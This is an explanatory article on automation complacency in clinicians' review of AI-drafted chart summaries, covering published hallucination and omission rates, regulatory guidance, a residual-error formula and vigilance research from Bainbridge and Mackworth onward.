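# Automation complacency in the review of AI clinical summaries

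## AI chart summaries, the errors they make and the clinician who signs them

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little and so miss its failures. It has become a concern in hospitals, which now use AI language models to draft summaries of patients' records and rely on clinicians to catch the mistakes. If the drafts improve and mistakes become rare, clinicians may look for them less and miss a larger share of those that remain. How much this matters depends on what the drafts get wrong and how often.

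A chart summary is a short account of a patient's record, or chart, which holds many clinicians' notes, test results and orders from over many years. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), British general practitioners took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated record of ten consultations. A standard UK appointment lasts ten minutes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, summarized the same records in a median of 16 seconds. Hospitals want these tools because they save time, but a clinician who checked every line of a summary against the record would lose most of the time saved.

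### From record to signature

A pilot at Stanford Health Care shows how a summary usually reaches the record. The tool drafted discharge summaries, which explain a hospital stay to whoever treats the patient next. According to the medical information service epocrates, it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked by drafting each summary, refining it and checking it for hallucinations. It linked each statement to its source note and emailed the draft overnight to the attending physician, who could use it, edit it or ignore it. Each summary contained a line on why the patient came in, an overview of the admission and a structured summary for each diagnosis (Stanford University, 2026).

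Once the physician signs the text, it becomes part of the legal record. A family doctor or specialist may read it next or, increasingly, another language model may process it. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk for an April 2026 workshop at the US National Academies, the emergency physician John Lee used the phrase "laundered history" to describe how the next AI summary can present an error from the signed note as established fact.

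Other chart summaries only prepare a doctor for a visit and may have no signing step. Review then means that the doctor notices a mistake before acting on it. Some tools, such as the University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero* (2026), link to the source documents, which makes the check easier.

Much of the evidence on how clinicians review AI text comes from two related products, ambient scribes and tools that draft messages to patients. An ambient scribe drafts the visit note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic record software, released one in February 2026 (TechTarget, 2026). Message tools draft text such as comments on a test result, which a clinician then edits and sends. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston hospital group, has sent more than 55,000 messages written with such help. A doctor reviewing a scribe's note has recently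 seen the patient and can check the note against memory. A drafted message is short and usually concerns a result already on the screen. A chart summary, however, condenses documents that the reviewer may never have opened, so findings about scribes and messages apply only partly to chart summaries.

### Terms for errors and for review

A *fabrication*, also called a hallucination, is a statement in the summary that the chart does not support. An *omission* is a clinically important fact in the chart that is missing from the summary. Omissions are harder to find because the summary contains no doubtful sentence for a reader to check against the chart. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that finding an omission means going through the chart, deciding which facts matter and then looking for each of them in the summary.

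The *error rate* is the share of AI drafts that contain an error before review. The *catch rate* is the share of the errors in those drafts that the reviewing clinician finds and corrects. A *residual error* is one that remains after review. If 100 drafts contain a total of 40 errors and clinicians correct 30, the catch rate is 75% and 10 residual errors enter the record. The number of residual errors therefore depends on the quality of both the drafts and the review.

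### One error in full

At the workshop where Lee spoke, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" in the note.

The patient had been taking the drug, and older entries in her chart would presumably have agreed with the note, so a colleague who had not been in the room would have had little reason to question the instruction. Yazdany could catch the error from memory, provided she read that line. The note fabricates an instruction that nobody gave and omits the decision to stop the drug. Yazdany's slides do not show whether anyone corrected it before it was signed. If it was signed uncorrected, another doctor could have renewed a drug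 that was harming the patient, and a later chart summary could have repeated the instruction from a signed source. Yazdany does not use the scribe's draft of the assessment and plan for her own notes, because she regards writing that section as part of her clinical reasoning.

In May 2026 Ontario's Auditor General reported inaccuracies in the output of all 20 AI scribes that the province's doctors could choose from, according to *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a paper by Idem Labs, a consultancy that sells audits of such tools. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine fabricated content.

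### How often drafts contain errors

Most published error rates describe models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits at UCSF. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note and found no errors in 33% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42%, relevant omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. A statement counted as an inaccuracy if it contradicted the note, and as a hallucination only if the correct value appeared nowhere in the note.

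The notes in this study had names and other identifying details blanked out, which raised the error count. GPT-4's guesses at the blanks made up 15 of the 48 hallucinations, and this mistake would not arise in a live chart. But each summary covered a single note of about 800 words, which kept the count down because condensing years of records is far harder. Few of the errors looked dangerous. An attending physician scored them for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the mean was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, which indicates potential permanent harm or worse. In the worst one, GPT-4 filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

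In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians at UCSF compared physician and AI narratives of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. The AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' narratives 1.82. The reviewers still rated the two about equal in overall quality and found the AI narratives more concise and coherent. Potential harm was low for both, though higher for the AI narratives (0.84 against 0.36). *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

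AI summaries are not always less accurate than clinicians' summaries. In a study by Shemtob and colleagues that used short, simulated records, raters noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's 70 summaries and 12 in the clinicians' 70. They also judged GPT-4 less likely to leave out something important.

On real charts, omission is usually the larger problem. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego who tried Epic's own chart summary tool in 2024, when it ran on the original GPT-4. In comments on 147 summaries, they mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate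 where the cardiologist had written severe. Because the physicians chose what to comment on, these counts are minimums and not error rates. The tool could take in only 8,192 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word), which sometimes limited it to two notes, whereas current models accept far more.

A Dutch hospital found the same pattern in April 2025 with a tool built into its record system. Blinded clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries for *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* and rated the AI versions about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

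### Rates per sentence and rates per summary

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported a much lower hallucination rate of 1.47%, and an omission rate of 3.45%. The study used notes drafted from transcripts of mock consultations, so it belongs with the evidence on scribes. Clinicians checked 450 notes sentence by sentence and marked 191 of 12,999 sentences as hallucinated. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

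The 1.47% rate is not directly comparable with the 42% from the UCSF emergency summaries, because the first counts sentences and the second counts whole summaries. Notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues ran to about 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853²⁹). Errors may cluster in a few notes, which would lower that figure, but it cannot exceed 42%, because the 191 hallucinated sentences can appear in at most 191 of the 450 notes. The two studies may therefore have seen fairly similar rates of hallucination per document.

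The omission rate has a different denominator, the number of sentences in the transcripts. Of those 49,590 sentences, 1,712 had content that should have been in the note but was not. That is an average of 3.8 omitted sentences per note, about 0.6 of them major. The per-note figure is the useful one for a clinician reviewing a draft.

Reported error rates also depend on how a study defines an error. A note may state a diagnosis that nobody said aloud but that a clinician would infer from the medication list. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 15–35% in earlier work on clinical notes and argues that the strict criteria behind such figures count ordinary medical inference as fabrication.

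### Whether drafts have become more accurate

People who worry about complacency assume that drafts are improving. The cleanest test is to have the same reviewers check drafts that an older and a newer model wrote from the same records, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

| Share of 100 summaries with | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 10% | 33% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
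| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |

Accuracy rose between the two models, almost entirely because there were fewer false statements. Omissions were about as common with both. The comparison doesn't include models newer than GPT-4.

Asgari and colleagues cite an older study of the same mock consultations in which BART, a much smaller language model, averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note. Their own totals work out to 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note. The two teams used different reviewers and categories, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Error rates also depend on how the model is used. Rewording the prompt cut the number of major hallucinations in a batch of 25 notes from 4 to 1, while adding a step that first broke the transcript into separate facts raised it to 25. Two hospitals running the same model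 could therefore have quite different error rates.

Measurements from 2026 show that newer models still omit information. Lin and colleagues, at Stanford, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model from the Stanford pilot, to summarize 25 hospital stays, then ran software that proposed up to ten possible omissions in each summary. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the proposals, and the summaries averaged 5.6 omissions confirmed by at least one of them. A competing detection method found an average of only 3.3 in the same summaries, so the count depends a good deal on the method, and a physician reading unaided might well notice even fewer.

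*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models on invented but realistic patient charts. The best summarizer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards including the relevant findings and penalizes including others. GPT 5.3 scored 0.49, and the small open model Gemma 3 scored 0.39. More capable models generally did better, but even the best missed roughly half of the relevant findings. This is not an error rate in the ordinary sense, because the answer key for a single patient could list 20 findings. Seven physicians who took the same test averaged 0.05, presumably because doctors do not write summaries as inventories.

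AI systems also still make false statements about what a chart contains. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents working inside a record system, includes a case in which Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a stomach-acid drug that the chart listed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made fewer such errors, apparently because it looked up more of the chart before answering.

Limited evidence therefore supports the assumption behind the worry about complacency, that AI summaries have improved, for fabrications and inaccuracies. The evidence that omissions have decreased is weak, so a clinician who checks less carefully because the sentences in a summary are now nearly always true could miss what it leaves out.

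### Scale of use

Epic stated in February 2026 that clinicians used its chart summary feature more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. At that volume, errors in 1% of summaries would mean 160,000 flawed summaries a month. By August, more than 300 health systems were using Epic's AI summaries for doctors and nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). In an Epic survey, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on other hospitals' records had shown them information they would not otherwise have found. This is a real benefit, but the reader has no independent knowledge of that information to check the summary against.

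Hospitals' own tools have spread quickly too. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe Scout, a tool that searches and summarizes charts and cites its sources. They counted 1,768 clinical users within 29 days of its system-wide launch, even though users had to take a training course before using it.

### What official guidance asks of the clinician

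Health authorities mostly rely on clinicians to catch errors in AI text. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries that relate to AI scribes, 13 of which address scribes directly. The most consistent rule in those 13 is that AI text remains a draft until a clinician has reviewed or authenticated it. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Manitoba's medical regulator tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters the record. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further and expects the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone reviews it.

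These documents concern scribes, but much the same applies to chart summaries. Kahl and colleagues write that the physician is responsible for verifying the summary and would be liable for acting on wrong information in it.

The guidance is much vaguer about how to check the summaries. Atiku found that many documents state the duty without specifying a method or an amount of time, and argues that calling the text a draft moves the risk from the software to the person who signs. He recommends that authorities define reasonable verification and protect time for it. Whether review should remain the main safeguard is a separate dispute. An English NHS centre that tested several scribes found errors in the summaries of every one and concluded that clinicians must always check them. It also found that a supplier's accuracy shifted as the supplier updated its algorithms, so a doctor who has learned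 where one version tends to go wrong may look in the wrong place after the next update. Two of the bodies in the analysis recognize that the checker can also fail. NHS England warns adopters about over-reliance and automation bias, and Manitoba's regulator warns its doctors about complacency.

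## The argument that better summaries get weaker review

The warnings from NHS England and Manitoba rest on an argument about forty years older than AI chart summaries. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial process plants and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

### Bainbridge's monitoring irony

Bainbridge argues that automation leaves the human operator two jobs: watching that the automatic system works correctly, and taking over or calling for help when it does not. Watching is harder than it looks. A company installs automatic control because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the work well.

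Bainbridge gave several reasons why this check tends to fail. Vigilance experiments from 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities and that an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm breaks, and operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

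If a computer decides faster than its operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Not all of these points apply to chart summaries. The half-hour limit has little bearing on a clinician who reads a summary for a minute or two and then turns to the patient. The claim about equipment that has long worked acceptably does not depend on long monitoring, and it is the one that people who worry about AI summaries repeat. Bainbridge stated it as an observation and cited no experiment for it. Her point about acceptability also applies, since a clinician who has not read the chart can judge only whether the summary is plausible. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a fluent summary with a wrong drug dose does not.

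Bainbridge also considered deliberately making failures more frequent to keep operators alert, but called this a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. More than thirty years later, Barry Strauch reviewed accidents since then in a follow-up also titled *Ironies of Automation* (2017) and found the problems she described still unresolved.

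### The argument in medicine

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) applied the argument to medical AI in a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. They argue that human vigilance is unreliable and that health care relies on it too heavily to keep AI safe. They suggest ways to design for more effective vigilance and do not propose abandoning review.

An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the mechanism more fully. As AI tools spread, clinicians move from making decisions and writing text to reviewing model output, and become "the final filter". If the model rarely makes errors, they may grow less vigilant over time and miss the few it does make. The brief calls this a vigilance decrement, but in psychology that term usually means a decline in detection during a single long monitoring session. What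 AHRQ describes is closer to automation complacency.

*Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* (2024), a position statement from the Society of General Internal Medicine, objects to the reviewing role itself. It calls it a "bold supposition" that doctors will simply supervise AI and check its facts. The society would prefer tools so dependable that doctors need not question them, just as pilots need not question the accuracy of GPS. Complacency would not matter with a tool that dependable, but the argument concerns the period before then, when a tool is good enough to earn trust and still makes mistakes.

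*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. This policy assumes that clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably find and correct a machine's errors. These sources are commentaries and guidance, so evidence on whether they are right about chart summaries has to come from elsewhere.

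### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Errors in the drafts become rarer.
2. Reviewers scrutinize drafts less when errors are rarer.
3. Less scrutiny lowers the catch rate.
4. The catch rate falls enough to cancel the gain from better drafts.

The evidence that errors are becoming rarer is reasonable for fabrications and weak for omissions, as the comparisons of older and newer models showed.

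Economists have given a reason other than boredom to expect reviewers to relax. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who reviews AI output and whose effort the employer cannot see. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* corrects a wrong output with probability *q(e)*. If the employer pays *R* for each output that ends up correct, a little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *q′(e)*, where *q′(e)* is the extra chance of correcting a wrong output. The reviewer stops adding effort when the extra pay no longer makes up for it. If *p* falls from 10% to 2%, the employer has to pay five times as much per correct output to get the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without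 limit as *p* approaches zero.

The result extends earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, on what they called the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that managers might rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Hospitals do not usually pay doctors per correct summary, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But much of what a doctor gains by checking, such as avoiding a lawsuit or a harmed patient, also depends on there being an error to find. The model leaves out professional duty, which may not weaken as errors become rarer.

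Survey evidence points in the same direction. Health professionals surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) checked AI-drafted clinical text at a mean rate of 70%, although most users had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Respondents checked less completely if they trusted the tools more, and more completely if they had encountered errors. This fits the idea that people adjust their checking to how reliable they have found the tools, but the finding was exploratory, and a survey correlation cannot show that rarer errors caused anyone to check less.

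The third premise is less obvious than it sounds, because a reviewer could check less and still catch nearly as much. The survey's discussion suggests that experienced users may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong and skim the rest. How many more errors are missed depends on what the reviewer stops checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ) and κ is the average time it takes to find one. With Lijo's illustrative κ of five minutes, ten minutes of checking finds 86% of errors and five minutes finds 63%. Halving the time therefore nearly triples the share of errors missed, from 14% to 37%.

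Reading the summary carefully helps less with omissions than with other errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about AI in legal work, argues that nothing in a draft points to what is absent, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. A doctor who reads the summary twice as carefully without opening the chart will find hardly any more omissions, unless she remembers or suspects that something is missing. She therefore loses little by reading the summary less carefully, but she will miss more omissions if she stops checking the chart.

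### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People draw three different conclusions from this argument, and they need different premises.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer errors in number | Errors become rarer |
| Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors | Errors become rarer, reviewers relax, and the catch rate falls as a result |
| More errors reach the record | All of that, and the catch rate falls by more than enough to cancel the gain |

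The number of corrections can fall even when clinicians review just as carefully. If 1,000 drafts contain 100 errors and clinicians catch 70% of them, they make 70 corrections. If the next model leaves 20 errors in the same number of drafts and they still catch 70%, they make 14. A manager who saw only that corrections had dropped by four fifths might wrongly suspect that the clinicians had stopped reading the drafts.

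The claim that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors is about attention. It can be true while patients become safer, and it doesn't by itself mean that the medical record gets worse. AHRQ's wording, that clinicians may fail to catch the few errors that occur, fits either a smaller share caught or a worse record. Much of the alarm about complacency comes from reading this wording to mean that the record gets worse, when the reasons given support only the claim that reviewers catch a smaller share.

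### The residual-error formula

Let *p* be the error rate, treating each flawed draft as having one error, and let *m* be the miss rate, which is 1 minus the catch rate. The share of summaries that still contain an error after review is

*r* = *p* × *m*.

Yin and colleagues use the same expression for the chance that a reviewed output is wrong. It assumes that reviewers add no errors while editing.

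Write *p*₁ and *m*₁ for the old model and *p*₂ and *m*₂ for the new one. The residual rate rises only if *p*₂*m*₂ is greater than *p*₁*m*₁, or equivalently if

*m*₂ / *m*₁ > *p*₁ / *p*₂.

The record gets worse only if the reviewers' miss rate grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks. If the new model makes a fifth as many errors, reviewers would have to become more than five times as likely to miss each one.

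Reviewers can miss at most 100% of errors, which limits the harm from weaker review. If nobody reads the drafts, the residual rate equals the error rate, *p*₂. So if *p*₂ is below the old residual rate, *r*₁, the new drafts are more accurate unread than the old ones were after review, and no loss of vigilance can raise the residual rate above *r*₁.

Two invented hospitals show both outcomes. Each row gives figures per 1,000 summaries.

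| | Errors in drafts | Catch rate | Errors caught | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, old model | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Hospital A, new model | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Hospital B, old model | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Hospital B, new model | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |

Clinicians at Hospital A used to catch most errors and now miss most of them, but the record still has fewer than half as many errors as before. The bound guarantees some improvement here because the new drafts contain 20 errors, fewer than the 30 that remained in the old summaries after review. The record would therefore have fewer errors than before even if every doctor signed the drafts without reading them.

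Hospital B's reviewers are still fairly good, and twice as likely to catch an error as Hospital A's, but more errors now get past them than before. Errors in the drafts fell by a factor of 2.5, while the miss rate rose by a factor of 4, from 10% to 40%. With the new model, the reviewers would have had to catch 75% of errors to keep the number they missed from rising.

Hospitals with the best review have the most to lose from its decline, because the more errors clinicians catch, the more a model must improve to rule out a worse result from complacency. If clinicians catch 70% of errors, a model that makes about 3.3 times fewer errors is enough, since no more errors would get through than before even if clinicians stopped catching any. The model must make 10 times fewer errors if clinicians catch 90%, and 20 times fewer if they catch 95%.

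Real improvements can be much smaller than these. Williams and colleagues compared two models that summarized emergency notes, and the share of summaries with any error fell from 90% with the older model to 67% with the newer one, a factor of about 1.3. If reviewers had caught half of the older model's errors, a fall in the catch rate to 33% would have cancelled the gain. At these error rates, the bound is useful only if reviewers caught no more than about a quarter of the older model's errors.

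A hospital may also struggle to tell whether it resembles A or B. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that face a flood of AI text, that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers detect. Hospital A would see its corrections fall from 70 to 6, and Hospital B from 90 to 24. The hospital whose record improved would have the steeper drop, which looks more like negligence. Somebody has to audit signed summaries against the charts to tell the two cases apart.

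### Whether lost vigilance can outweigh better drafts

In an early economic model by Susan Athey of Stanford and colleagues at the University of Toronto, improving an AI can sometimes harm a firm if people respond by putting in less effort. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes this finding. Models like this show that the fourth premise is coherent, but not that it holds in a hospital, and their results depend on what the worker is trying to achieve and how accurately she judges the machine.

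Lijo's model gives the borderline case, in which weaker review exactly cancels the improvement in the AI's drafts. His checker knows the true error rate and minimizes total time, including the time someone later spends on missed errors. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed. The best policy leaves errors in about 0.85% of outputs, whatever the AI's error rate, until that rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Above that threshold, when the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the checker spends about eleven and a half minutes less on each output and becomes exactly ten times as likely to miss a given error.

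The cancellation is exact only if the checker reads for a set time. If she stops at the first error she finds, the residual rate rises as the AI improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts have an error to 0.84% when 2% do. The increase is small and is weak evidence about patients, but its direction is consistent with the complacency argument.

Overconfidence does more damage. A checker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does lets through ten times as many errors as she would if she knew the true rate, provided she still checks at all. But if she keeps overrating the AI by the same factor as it improves, the rate of errors left after review stays constant. In Lijo's model, better drafts make the record substantially worse only if reviewers overrate the new tool by more than they overrated the old one.

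Better summaries could plausibly get weaker review because clinicians judge how often the tool errs mostly by the errors they notice, and a draft with a missed error looks correct to them. At Hospital B, the old model made 100 errors and reviewers noticed 90, so their impression of the error rate was nearly right. The new model makes 40 errors and reviewers notice 24. If they take those 24 for the total, they underestimate the error rate by 40%, which gives them a reason to relax further.

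Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study overconfidence in a model with the same structure. The chance that a project fails is the chance that the AI gets it wrong times the chance that the worker doesn't fix it, and the worker divides a fixed number of hours among as many projects as she likes. If she judges the AI accurately, a better AI always increases the number of successful projects. If she overrates it by enough, that number falls over part of the range of AI quality as the AI improves, and at some levels of quality she would complete more projects successfully with no AI at all. Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct such misjudgements, because the tools change quickly and perform differently from task to task.

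However, they measure success by the total number of good projects, and medicine also has to count the bad ones. Their equations imply that as the AI improves, a larger share of projects fails, until the worker stops reviewing altogether. This happens even when she knows exactly how accurate the AI is. Suppose that setting up a project takes one unit of time. A worker without AI spends about 1.15 more units on each project, and 32% of her projects fail. With an AI that is right half the time, her best choice is to skip review. Half of her projects then fail, but she gets through so many more that her total successes rise by 57%. In the model a failed project earns nothing, but a wrong line in a patient's chart can injure someone. A hospital that filled the time saved on summaries with extra appointments would move some way towards this outcome, even if everyone there judged the software accurately.

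### Severity, volume and unopened charts

The formula counts every remaining error equally. At Hospital A the number of these errors falls from 30 to 14, so total harm would still rise if the average one became more than 2.1 times as harmful. That could happen if better models mainly eliminate the obvious mistakes. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* (2025), an ophthalmology study, mostly recorded obvious discrepancies but warns of errors that reviewers could miss at first look. One example is a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who does not take treatment reliably and should return in three months. The interval looks normal, and only someone who remembers the patient's history would object. Less visible errors also raise the miss rate, even if reviewers work just as hard.

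The formula gives different results for hallucinations and omissions. Between the two models that summarized emergency notes, the share of summaries with a hallucination fell by about a third, while the share with an omission fell by only 6%. Reviewers who relaxed because they saw fewer false statements would probably check less carefully for omissions too. The miss rate would have to rise by more than half for residual hallucinations to increase, but only by about 7% for residual omissions to increase. If the catch rate fell from 40% to 35%, for example, a hospital's records could contain fewer false statements but more omissions.

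The number of summaries also matters. Naito multiplies the number of outputs by the error rate and the miss rate to get the total of undetected errors. If Hospital A produced three times as many summaries with its new model, its undetected errors would rise from 30 to 42, even though each summary would be safer. Naito expects such growth mainly where anyone may submit work, as with patent applications, and not in AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its caseload. Chart summaries fall in between. The number of patients is limited, but software can summarize a chart at every visit and handover, and use of Epic's feature nearly tripled in about three months. A larger total isn't necessarily worse for patients, since many of the new summaries replace a hurried look at the chart or no look at all.

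The most serious gap in the formula may be that it ignores what happens after the reviewer signs the summary. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (2026), a commentary on AI scribes, emphasizes that other clinicians and staff use the finished record. Some of them catch mistakes when they go back to the original notes. Suppose that later readers at Hospital A used to open the chart often enough to find 60% of the errors that the first reviewer missed. Of the 30 residual errors, 12 would have gone on to affect a decision. If those readers come to trust the summaries and stop opening the chart, all 14 of the new residual errors get through, and Hospital A, which seemed safe from complacency, is slightly worse off than before. For the bound to hold once later readers are included, the new error rate would have to be below 12 per 1,000, the rate that remained after everyone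 had read the old summaries.

Readers who no longer open the chart also lose the chance to find errors already in it. A summary can accurately repeat an allergy entered for the wrong patient ten years ago. That summary contains no error by any of the usual definitions, so a hospital cannot use a fall in the AI's error rate to judge how many such mistakes its doctors have stopped finding.

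## Vigilance decrement, automation complacency and automation bias

The evidence for the second premise, that reviewers scrutinize drafts less when errors are rarer, comes mostly from laboratory studies with simulated radar screens and cockpits. Psychologists distinguish several reasons why people miss a machine's errors, but writers on medical AI tend to conflate them.

Suppose a chart summary lists apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, among a patient's current medicines. Her doctors stopped it last week after a bleed, and a note in the chart records the decision. Three clinicians could each miss this error for a different reason.

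One doctor is late in her shift and has been checking summaries for an hour without finding a mistake. She would have noticed the drug in the first few she read, but now she reads past it. This is a *vigilance decrement*, a decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. The term refers to the effect of the watching itself. Missing the drug after being awake all night is a different problem, although lack of sleep also makes monitoring harder.

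*Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than one should and therefore missing its failures. For example, a clinician who is also answering calls and entering orders might only glance at an AI summary because the summaries are usually right. The definition depends on a standard for adequate checking, and some researchers argue that monitoring a reliable system less can be optimal.

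The last clinician reads the summary closely at a quiet desk but does not open the chart. He considers the apixaban dose and finds it sensible. This is *automation bias*, using a machine's output in place of one's own judgement and search for information. Reading the summary more carefully would not help, because nothing in it looks wrong.

A break would help the clinician who has been reading for an hour, and fewer interruptions would help the busy one. The clinician at the quiet desk needs to check the chart. Real cases often mix these causes. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley treated both monitoring failures and biased decisions as results of relying on it too much. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part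 in both.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face, one step each second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022), this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some participants watched for two hours.

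*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on teams such as tank crews, reports that participants' accuracy in a vigilance test fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance, but performance rose sharply after the message, so at least part of the lost attention was recoverable without rest.

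Later experiments found the same decline in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In many of these experiments, people came to want more evidence before reporting a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. They also raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background, did not decline. Sensitivity declines mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or people have to hold information in memory.

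Checking one chart summary has little in common with the clock test. A wrong drug stays on the page, so a clinician can go back to the line, whereas the skip in the pointer's movement is over in a moment. She also sets her own pace, and the National Research Council chapter describes the pace of events as probably the most powerful influence on vigilance. People miss more signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same.

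Reviewing a long queue of drafts is closer to a vigilance task. Shalev compares vigilance to proofreading, where a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence and harder in a long text. A doctor who signs 40 discharge summaries in one sitting could plausibly do worse on the last ten. However, laboratory results for complex material conflict. In one experiment with three displays, detection began to fall from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. A hospital that found no difference between the first and last summaries in a queue therefore could not conclude that its doctors were catching most errors.

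In several vigilance studies, people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who had trained with rare ones, whichever frequency they faced afterwards. If this holds for text, doctors who learned to check summaries on the error-prone models of 2024 may stay more alert with a better model than colleagues who have only ever used the better one.

### The experiment with three tasks

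*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known complacency experiment. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment.

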